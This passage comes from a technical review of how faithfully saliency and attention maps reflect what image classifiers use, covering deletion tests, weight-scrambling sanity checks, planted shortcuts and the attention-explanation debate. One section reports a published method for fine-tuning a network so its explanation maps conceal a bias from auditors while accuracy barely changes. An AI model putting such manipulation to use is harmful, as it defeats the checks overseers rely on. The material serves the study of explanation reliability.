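Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR this way on a small scale. They generated data points of 16 numbers each, of which only the first four carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would have with a good order. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the numbers were gone and only informative ones remained. Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence that retraining is needed.

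But the planted answer describes which numbers are informative in the data, and the model may also rely on others. All 16 numbers also contained a shared disturbance. In a simpler version with two numbers, one is signal plus disturbance and the other is disturbance alone. The best rule subtracts the second from the first. The second number doesn't predict the label by itself, but setting it to zero ruins the output because the model needs it to remove the disturbance. Likewise, with 16 numbers, the best linear model uses the uninformative ones to cancel the disturbance. The fall in accuracy without retraining therefore at least partly reflected that model's actual dependence on those numbers.

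A planted feature tests faithfulness fairly only if researchers also confirm that the network uses it, for example by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes. This is easy with planted shortcuts, because a network that relies on one fails when it is removed. But these cases are artificial, and a method that finds a grey square in a corner may still miss a faint texture spread over a lung.

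### Scoring maps against outlines

Localisation scores compare a map with a region people have marked. The simplest is the pointing game, which counts a hit if the brightest point of the map lies inside the region and reports the share of hits. Another common score, intersection over union, keeps the part of the map above a threshold and divides its overlap with the region by the area the two cover together.

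Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also use the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the region. They divide it by the region's share of the image and call the result lift. If a tumour covers 10% of a scan and contains 30% of the map's brightness, the lift is 3. A uniform map has a lift of 1.

These scores can lead to different conclusions about the same method. Grad-CAM passed the pointing game on 89% of everyday photographs but only 20% of brain scans, while its median lift was about the same on both, at 1.53 and 1.65. The objects in the photographs covered 44% of the image on average, so they were hard to miss. Pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the scan, less than one cell of the last feature map, and Grad-CAM's brightest point landed on them in 1.3% of cases. A map this coarse would often miss the tumour even if the network relied only on the tumour.

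A faithful map scores badly on all these measures if the network relies on something outside the marked region, as in the scanner-mark example. A map can also score well when it hardly depends on what the network has learned. In the brain-scan comparison, LayerCAM had the best pointing score of the eight existing methods, at 31%. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's final layer with random numbers, the network could no longer diagnose anything, but LayerCAM's maps barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between old and new.

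Their own method shows that localisation and deletion can disagree. Adding a finer layer to its maps raised the pointing score on brain scans from 26% to 43% but worsened the deletion area from 0.453 to 0.510, while insertion hardly changed. They blame the deletion test, because replacing brain tissue produces images far from the training data. That may well be right, but anyone whose method scores badly on deletion could give the same explanation.

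### Checking the measures themselves

Researchers cannot directly check whether a faithfulness score is valid, because nobody has the true attribution map for an ordinary network, but they can check whether the score is reliable. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) describes one such check, which ranks the methods separately on each image and measures how well the rankings agree. If they disagree, the average score is little help in choosing a method for the next image. Agreement would not prove that the score measures faithfulness, since the score could be biased in the same way on every image.

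*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) applied checks of this kind to existing measures and found them unreliable for the network it tested. It recommends using several measures and trying to understand why they differ.

Researchers have since started to vary the fill. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred fills. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of perturbation and examines how other choices would change the scores. It also optimises its maps for the insertion and deletion areas. A good score therefore partly reflects that optimisation, and fills not used in it are a more informative test.

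### Wafer maps

In May 2026, Jia and colleagues published an audit showing how much can depend on the fill. Their images are maps of silicon wafers, in which each pixel marks background, a working chip or a defective one. They trained four kinds of network to recognise patterns of defects. They used Grad-CAM for three of them: two CNNs (a ResNet-18 with CBAM and a DenseNet-121) and Swin-Tiny, a transformer that arranges its features in a grid as a CNN does.

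The fourth, ViT-Tiny, is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and uses attention weights to pass information between them. Its maps came from attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the result. The table gives the deletion areas, where lower is better. The first column of numbers averages three training runs, and each of the other columns comes from a single run.

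| Network and map | Deletion, filled with zeros | Deletion, filled with blur | RISE map instead, filled with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

With a zero fill, attention rollout looks more than twice as faithful as any of the Grad-CAM maps. With a blur fill, the order largely reverses, and both CNNs score better than both transformers. Averaging the two results would hide this reversal, giving ViT-Tiny 0.45 and the ResNet 0.53, which looks like a modest but clear win for attention.

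Jia and colleagues prefer zeros to blur here because zero is the background value, so it removes a defect completely. Blur may rebuild a compact cluster of defects from its neighbours, which would penalise a map that had marked the cluster precisely. This argument is reasonable for wafers, but it would not apply to photographs, where a zero is a black pixel that may be part of an object.

The four networks have similar scores in the RISE column, where they all get the same kind of map, so the gap between them seems to come mostly from the maps. RISE also scores better than every other map, but it has an advantage in this test because it builds its maps by setting parts of the image to zero, which is also how the test removes pixels.

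RISE did much worse on a second set of images, photographs of industrial products with and without defects. For the ResNet, its deletion area was 0.886, compared with 0.413 for Grad-CAM. Attention rollout overlapped best with the marked defects but had the worst deletion area of the four original pairings, at 0.770. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score applies to a combination of network, explanation method and fill. They trained each network only once for the photographs, so the exact figures there are less reliable.

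### Breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) compared ways to remove patches from breast MRI scans. The network, also a transformer, classified scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The study replaced patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in each scan. It also tried attention masking, which leaves the image unchanged and excludes the chosen patches from the transformer's calculation.

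| Deletion area (lower is better) | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches are covered with black, Grad-CAM is barely better than a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. With attention masking, both are clearly better than random. Testing only with black patches could have suggested that none of the maps were useful. Black probably gave poor results because its value was below anything in the test scans, so covering any patches lowered the network's output.

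Which of the two best methods ranks higher also depends on the fill, but the differences between them are small and their confidence intervals overlap. The more important result is that the gap to random nearly disappears.

Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking for transformers. A convolution cannot skip pixels this way because it needs a value at every pixel it covers. *Activation-Deactivation*, the add-on for trained CNNs described earlier, is one attempt to get around this.

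Deletion follows the probability of one class, so it favours maps made for that class over maps that are the same for every class, as ordinary attention maps are. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.413 for attention rollout. Much of Grad-CAM's lead over attention therefore came from using maps specific to one class. CBAM's location maps would have the same disadvantage as attention maps, so a poor deletion score could mean only that they are not class-specific.

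## Whether attribution maps follow what the network uses

Deletion and insertion scores depend on what replaces the removed pixels, so they cannot show on their own whether attribution maps are faithful. Researchers have also tested the maps by changing the network instead of the image, and by training networks to rely on cues chosen in advance. These experiments are better at identifying unfaithful maps than at confirming that a map is faithful.

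### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the minimal requirement that if a map explains what a network has learned, erasing what the network learned should change the map.

The researchers erased what the network had learned in two ways. In one test, they replaced its weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared each new map with the original. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network again. The network was large enough to memorise the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but it learned no real connection between image and label. If a map of a CT scan looked the same after such training, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

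The networks were Inception v3 (a CNN trained on ImageNet) and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in a photograph remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the attributions changed, and the rank correlation between the original and new maps, computed with signs included, fell to about zero almost as soon as randomization began.

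The outline remains visible after scrambling because the formula multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is black, a bright pixel of 0.9 has an average gradient of 0.2, and a dark pixel of 0.1 has an average gradient of −0.2. Their attributions are 0.18 and −0.02. If scrambling reverses both gradients, the attributions become −0.18 and 0.02. A display that shows only the size of the attributions looks the same before and after scrambling, because the photograph's brightness dominates it.

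Guided backpropagation produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a neural network. Adebayo and colleagues show how a network's design can cause this. In a network with one random 3-by-3 filter, followed by ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it produced a positive value. That pattern is constant within a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the gradient traces edges even though the network has learned nothing. Since objects have edges, a viewer could easily mistake the result for an explanation.

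Grad-CAM passed partly because of how the maps were compared. Its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed when measured by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the local patterns of two images.

### Objections to the scrambling test

An attribution map may change little when the network's weights are randomized, even if the method works correctly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. An untrained network has nothing else to respond to, and a trained one should respond to the digit too, so even a perfect method might produce similar maps for both.

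They designed tasks in which the trained and untrained networks ought to differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of 50% of the digits, and the network had to detect which digits were incomplete. In another, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for an untrained one, so it passed this test.

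Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than scores, but these are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation maps never depend on what a network has learned. They conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad. Their result is less useful for an ordinary photograph with one central object, where the maps for a trained network and a random one may still look alike.

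Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the scrambling test and occlusion rank attribution methods very differently. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, although they had done worse under scrambling.

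One cause is that noisy maps can score well on the test. SSIM contains the covariance of the two maps, which is close to zero if the maps are independent random noise. A method that ignored the network and returned new noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so some of their success on the test may come from noise rather than from sensitivity to the weights.

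Randomizing the upper layers also changes the network less than one might expect. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers cannot depend on it, whatever their weights, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues give a formula for the case where strong and weak activations are equally numerous. If each strong activation is at least three times as large as any weak one, and the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group outweighs it under random weights at most about 10% of the time.

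Skip connections also limit the effect of randomising a layer. When the researchers randomised a single layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the logits remained correlated with the original ones. The network's behaviour had changed only partly, so a faithful map should have changed only partly too.

Several members of this team invented LRP, which does badly under scrambling, and their competing evidence comes from an occlusion test that they acknowledge has its own problems. Neither fact affects their argument about noise, which follows from the formula for SSIM. They accept that a map should respond to the weights, and recommend using the scrambling test to pass or fail a method, not to rank the methods that pass.

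Later work also treats scrambling a network's layers as a limited test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambles the last three layers of a VGG-16, but only as a complementary check, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls such tests necessary but not sufficient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found that maps computed from a completely randomised ResNet-34 scored slightly better on deletion than maps of random noise. A better-than-chance deletion score may therefore come partly from the network's architecture rather than from anything it has learned.

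### Shortcuts that researchers planted

A map that depends on the weights may still not help anyone find a network's mistakes. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who receives a network for reading knee X-rays, unaware that the network relies on a hospital tag. They asked whether explanations would reveal this reliance.

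They used three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds. In each, they added a false cue (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. In the bone-age task, for example, they put the tag "MGH" on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

They then confirmed that the network used the cue by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the class linked to the cue. A network counted as relying on the cue if this rate was above 85%. A normal network had to stay below 10% for every cue and every class.

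The study covered plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. The table gives the SSIM between pairs of maps for the bone-age task. Adebayo and colleagues interpreted values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The "ideal map" marks only the cue.

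| Maps compared | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the cue, and the ideal map | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Network that relies on the cue, and the ideal map | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Normal network shown the cue, and the ideal map | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both networks, on images without the cue | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
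| Both networks, on images without the cue | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The maps highlight the tag fairly well if the engineer already suspects it and looks at images that contain it. They do not highlight the blur, even for someone who knows about it.

The maps can also highlight a tag that the network ignores. Maps from normal networks, which ignore the tag, still resembled the ideal map moderately well on tagged images. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for networks that ignored the tag (0.76) than for networks that relied on it (0.71). A tag that appears bright in a map is therefore poor evidence that the network used it. The tag's sharp edges and contrast with its surroundings may be enough to produce large gradients.

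An engineer who does not suspect a cue, such as a tag on an X-ray, may only look at images without it, and maps of those images cannot highlight it. On such images, the two networks' guided backpropagation maps were hard to tell apart. The other methods' maps differed more, but this is hard to interpret because two normal networks trained separately would also produce somewhat different maps.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants looked at the output of a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using it. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible false cues but not the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and the rest saw only the predictions. One of the other kinds, TCAV, measures how strongly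 a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images.

| Median rating | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Network relying on a cue, not warned | Network relying on a cue, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad maps made people somewhat more cautious about the defective network, but they did not reject it. Their median rating was 3, and the warning did not lower it further. Only warned participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the network. TCAV could help them because somebody had already thought of the cue and collected examples of it.

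The maps of doctors and nurses that Selvaraju and colleagues studied fit this pattern because they highlighted faces and hairstyles, which anyone familiar with gender stereotypes would recognise as suspicious. But the results of the 2022 study may not apply exactly to Grad-CAM, whose smoother maps might make a tag easier to spot.

### How averaging misplaces the evidence

Averaging gradients can leave a Grad-CAM map blank, as an earlier example showed, or make it highlight places that counted against the prediction.

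Grad-CAM can give the same score to a cell that raised a class's logit and a cell that lowered it. Suppose a 2-by-2 feature map has a 4 at the top left, a 4 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. A final linear layer, without pooling, gives the top-left cell a weight of 3, the bottom-right cell a weight of −1 and the others a weight of 0. The top left then adds 12 to the logit and the bottom right subtracts 4. The gradients equal the weights, and their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by this average, so each gets a score of 2.

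Draelos and Carin explain that Grad-CAM can only rescale or invert a feature map as a whole, so it loses any differences in weight or sign between the map's cells. HiResCAM skips the averaging and returns 12 and −4. In some of their chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM map might have rejected a network that relied on the right organ.

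The objection does not affect standard ResNets and DenseNets, because the two methods produce the same map for them. HiResCAM's guarantee holds only for CNNs with one final linear layer.

Draelos and Carin suggest that when a map is provably exact, localisation can be used to judge the network instead of the map. In their experiments on everyday photographs, HiResCAM maps overlapped the objects with an average intersection over union of only about 29%. They infer that the networks partly used the background. This is plausible, but a network that identified dogs entirely by their faces would also get a low score, because the region labelled as the object covers the whole dog.

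### Changing the map but not the answer

*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a hypothetical developer who discovers that a program for predicting income relies on race and sex. The developer leaves the bias in place and trains the program a little further so that its explanations no longer show the bias. A regulator who checks only accuracy and explanations would see nothing wrong.

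They did this to three ImageNet classifiers by using a "fooling loss" in place of an explanation loss. It is low when the map is misleading in the chosen way. One version trained the network to produce a bright frame around the edge of every image. Another dimmed the pixels that the original map had ranked highest, and another moved the map's centre of mass. The last swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in images containing both. These are the results for a ResNet-50 trained to mislead Grad-CAM:

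| Manipulation | Maps that met the criterion for success | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.1% |
| Bright frame | 97.3% | 74.2% |
| Dimming the top-ranked pixels | 99.9% | 74.7% |
| Moving the centre | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| Swapping elephant and fire truck | 76.0% and 87.5% | 75.9% |

The first three manipulations worked on 10,000 validation images, so the network had not just memorised false maps for particular pictures. Across all networks and manipulations, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. On a DenseNet-121, however, the swap succeeded for at most 4% of images.

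Heo and colleagues tested whether the extra training had also changed which pixels the network relied on, in which case the new maps could be faithful. They used a DenseNet-121 that had been trained to lower the map scores of its originally top-ranked pixels. When they disturbed pixels in the order given by the original network's map, the outputs of the original and altered networks fell almost identically. Disturbing pixels in the order given by the altered network's own map lowered the output less than a random order did. In this case at least, the altered network still relied on much the same pixels, and its new map was wrong.

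This works on ResNet-50 even though the Grad-CAM sum is exact for that network. The sum is exact for cells, not pixels, and extra training could carry information about an object in the centre into cells at the border. The map would then be accurate for the cells but not for the pixels under them. Heo and colleagues explain more generally that two networks can classify the same images equally well and still have very different gradients.

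Some methods are harder to manipulate. The researchers could get convincing false SmoothGrad maps from a VGG-19 only by giving up about 10 points of top-5 accuracy. Comparing methods might expose a manipulation, but it is not reliable protection. When the researchers trained the ResNet-50 to put a bright frame in its Grad-CAM maps, only 0.8% of its LRP maps met the same criterion, but training it to mislead LRP also altered 42% of the Grad-CAM maps.

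This kind of manipulation takes deliberate effort, and its success does not imply that ordinary training produces misleading maps. The manipulation matters most when the network's supplier has something to hide.

### A limit on what attributions can guarantee

Even without manipulation, attributions are not a reliable way to answer some questions about a network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved this for methods that are complete (the attributions add up to the change in output) and linear (the attributions for a weighted sum of networks are the same weighted sum of each network's attributions). Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

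Suppose a user wants to infer from an attribution whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output. Any rule for doing this has a sensitivity, the rate at which it correctly answers yes, and a specificity, the rate at which it correctly answers no. The theorem states that, in the worst case over the possible models,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1. No rule based on these attributions can therefore guarantee anything better than guessing.

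Two functions of one input show how this happens:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

The functions f and g both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a complete method gives the input an attribution of 1 in both cases. But g rises to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. At x = 1, a small increase in the input raises f and lowers g, even though the attribution is the same for both.

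The same construction works for networks with many inputs because integrated gradients is linear. The difference g − f is zero at both ends of the path, so its attribution is zero. Adding g − f to any network, as a function of one pixel, therefore changes how the output responds near the image but leaves every attribution unchanged.

This is a worst-case theorem, so it does not show that integrated gradients misleads people about a typical trained network, and the attributions still add up to the total change from the baseline. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them, and in the example they give the right answers of 1 and −1. Grad-CAM's finished map is not complete either, but a map that the theorem does not cover can still be unfaithful.

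Despite the theorem, a user who wants to know what happens at x = 1.1 can simply run the network there, which gives 1.1 for f or 0.9 for g. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first stating the question precisely, because repeated runs of the network can then answer it better than many elaborate attribution methods. Occluding a known cue is an example of this approach.

### No clear winner among recent comparisons

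Results from 2026 do not show that one method is best for CNNs. In the wafer-map audit, RISE did better on one set of images and Grad-CAM on another.

In the breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues found that Grad-CAM scored better than HiResCAM on insertion as well as deletion. The areas under the insertion curve, where higher is better, were 0.637 for Grad-CAM, 0.583 for HiResCAM and 0.505 for a random order. The proof about HiResCAM does not apply here because further transformer layers combined the slices of each scan before the final prediction. The network was also only 57% accurate.

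In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) projected individual feature maps from four CNNs back into images. Each projection retained much of the whole scene, including the background. Shu then combined the feature maps with positive weights for the predicted class, and separately combined those with negative weights. The object accounted for a similar share of the energy in each combination, but a much larger share in their sum, because background content that they shared largely cancelled out.

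This favours methods that sum all the feature maps with their signs, as CAM and Grad-CAM do before the final ReLU. A map made from one strong feature map, or only from those with positive weights, could exaggerate the role of the background. But Shu measured where the energy lies in reconstructed images, and a sum concentrated on the object does not prove that the prediction depended only on the object.

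### Where maps are still useful

Maps have worked best as a source of suspicions that researchers then test by changing the image. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, did this on a large scale:

1. They took a ResNet-50 that had learned to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images, because the internal features of such networks are often easier for people to recognise. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they picked the five features that contributed most to the class score.
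2. They showed online workers the five images with the strongest response to each feature, with heatmaps of where it responded. The workers decided whether the feature belonged to the object, to a separate object or to the background.
3. They used the heatmaps of many more images to add noise to the marked regions, and measured how far the accuracy of ordinary networks fell.

The workers judged that 160 of the 1,160 features were not part of the object, and 93 classes had at least one such feature. For the class "drake", adding noise to any of these features lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while adding it to any feature of the bird lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Adding noise also makes images unfamiliar, but this distorts a comparison between two regions in the same class less than it distorts a single deletion score.

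Heatmaps alone were sometimes ambiguous even here. One covered both a cougar and some wires, and the researchers had to alter the image to strengthen the feature before they could tell that it responded to the wires. Singla and Feizi also warn that their approach may miss cues that have no specific location in the image.

An engineer who suspects that a network relies on a particular cue can follow the advice of Adebayo and colleagues and compute maps for the class linked to that cue, on images that contain it. The engineer should then remove the cue and check whether the prediction changes, since the maps also highlighted tags that networks ignored. In a CNN with one final linear layer, HiResCAM can also show exactly how much each cell of the last feature maps contributed to a logit, which helps to trace an error within the network. A map that highlights only the tumour is not evidence that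 the network is free of shortcuts that nobody suspects.

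## Whether attention maps follow what the network uses

An attention map can mislead because a region's contribution to a class score also depends on its feature value and on the weight that later layers give it. In a simple network, the contribution is the product of all three numbers:

| Region | Feature value | Attention weight | Later weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
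| B | 5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 |

A looks three times as bright as B on the map, but B contributes about eight times as much to the score. Setting A's attention weight to zero would lower the score from 1.68 to 1.5, while setting B's to zero would lower it to 0.18.

*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) also warns that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially to how a network classifies a microscope slide. The paper attributes this to non-linear steps in the network, but it also happens in the example above, which has no such steps.

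### A dispute that began with text

The argument over whether attention follows what a network uses began with networks that read text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran three tests on networks that compute an internal state for each word, average the states using attention weights, and classify the average.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention with gradients and with the change in output when they left a word out. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, and on posts about hockey and baseball it was only about 0.1. Next they shuffled the attention weights among the words, which often changed the output very little. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the output almost the same. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste"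 and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. They argue that it is misleading to explain a prediction with a heatmap when a very different one would have led to the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but objected to the other two. Shuffling the weights shows little if the network never needed attention. On news articles, a network that weighted all words equally had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. The gap was larger on hospital notes of patients with and without diabetes, where the F1 score was 0.706 with equal weights and 0.775 with learned attention.

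Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes them. Perhaps no trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to copy the original outputs while producing different attention weights. This worked, although the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found.

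They then used both sets of weights in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, it scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter for the task, but this does not by itself show that the first network's output depended on those words.

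The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one, and they concede that their results should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation cautious. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone who wants faithful importance scores would use attention at all, since gradients and similar methods exist for that purpose.

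### Swapping the map in a CNN

Jain and Wallace suspect that attention matched gradients poorly because each internal state mixes information from the whole text, so a weight on one word's state also applies to information from other words. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. The same concern partly applies to images, because each cell in a CNN's later feature maps also mixes information from a wide area of the image. Jain and Wallace place convolutional networks between their two encoders, and think that careful design might make attention more reliable in these networks.

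The comparison with equal weights also applies here. CBAM's gain on ImageNet came almost entirely from its channel weights, so the network may hardly have needed the location map.

The shuffling test is harder to transfer because its result depends on how the network applies the weights. The classifier designed by Jetley and colleagues receives only a weighted average, so a new map can change its input completely. In the Attention Branch Network of Fukui and colleagues, the multiplier 1 + M lies between 1 and 2, so attention can weight one location at most twice as heavily as another. Shuffling that map might change the output little even if training had placed the weights well.

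Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues (2019), in *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map*, edited attention maps by hand. The network classified one photograph as a soccer ball, and its map highlighted the ball. When the researchers moved the highlight to the dog, the network classified the photograph as a Dalmatian. They edited the maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-152 with an attention branch had misclassified, and the network then classified 168 of them correctly.

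This shows that the map can affect the decision. But 832 predictions remained wrong, and the researchers did not report how many predictions random edits would have corrected. On deletion and insertion tests with bird photographs, the attention maps did better than Grad-CAM for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 but worse for ResNet-18. The area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.071 for the attention maps and 0.148 for Grad-CAM with ResNet-50, but 0.156 for the attention maps and 0.072 for Grad-CAM with ResNet-18.

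Rao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification*, used the swap in training. They kept the features fixed, replaced the attention maps with random ones, and trained the network so that the difference between the outputs with the learned and random maps favoured the correct class. Accuracy on bird species rose from 89.3% to 90.6%, so ordinary training had probably left the attention less useful than it could be. The overlap between the highlighted area and a box around the bird also rose, from 54.2% to 67.4%, but this measures localisation rather than whether the maps follow what the network uses.

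### Attention as a change to the features

In November 2026, Puhan and Priya published *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, which measures what attention does to the decision. If F is the set of features entering an attention module and W the weights, attention changes the features by

δF = (W − 1) ⊙ F

The study follows the margin M, which is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of its strongest rival. The actual effect of attention is the margin with the module switched on minus the margin with it bypassed. The predicted effect uses only the gradient d of the margin, computed at the features before attention:

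predicted change = d · δF

For example, if the margin is the sum of the contributions from regions A and B, it is 2 × 0.1 + 5 × 1 = 5.2 without attention and 1.68 with it, an actual change of −3.52. Attention changes the features by −0.2 in A and −3.5 in B, and the gradients are 0.1 and 1, so the predicted change is −0.2 × 0.1 − 3.5 × 1 = −3.52. The predicted and actual changes are equal because everything after the attention is linear.

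Puhan and Priya also compute a decision alignment score, the cosine of the angle between δF and d. It ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on the length of either vector. In the example it is almost −1, meaning that attention moved the features almost directly away from the correct class.

The researchers trained five CNNs on CIFAR-100, each with CBAM, SimAM or no attention. SimAM computes a weight for each value in the feature maps and has no trainable parameters. The attention networks had a module in every block, and the researchers bypassed only the last module. The table gives accuracy on the 10,000 test images and the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the margin.

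| Network | Accuracy, no attention | Accuracy, SimAM | Accuracy, CBAM | Correlation, SimAM | Correlation, CBAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.88% | 77.33% | 76.19% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-20 | 68.19% | 68.07% | 68.34% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.96% | 79.11% | 77.82% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-56 | 70.54% | 71.44% | 71.81% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.04% | 70.07% | 71.26% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

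Attention raised accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons, though some differences are tiny and the study doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs. The predictions were good for the last module in every network. The alignment score also correlated with the actual change, at 0.87 to 0.98.

The results were very different for early attention. Puhan and Priya trained more ResNet-18s, each with a single attention module in the last block of one of the network's four stages.

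| Position of the module | Accuracy, SimAM | Accuracy, CBAM | Correlation, SimAM | Correlation, CBAM | ReLUs switched, SimAM | ReLUs switched, CBAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 77.99% | 76.73% | −0.16 | −0.04 | 35.8% | 29.7% |
| Stage 2 | 76.66% | 76.52% | 0.28 | 0.68 | 28.7% | 31.1% |
| Stage 3 | 77.01% | 76.52% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 5.9% | 20.5% |
| Stage 4 | 76.39% | 76.45% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.9% | 8.0% |

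For SimAM in the first stage, the predicted direction of change was correct for only 35% of images. For CBAM in the second stage, the correlation was a moderate 0.68, but the predicted change was off by 14.39 on average, compared with 0.03 in the fourth stage.

### Why depth matters

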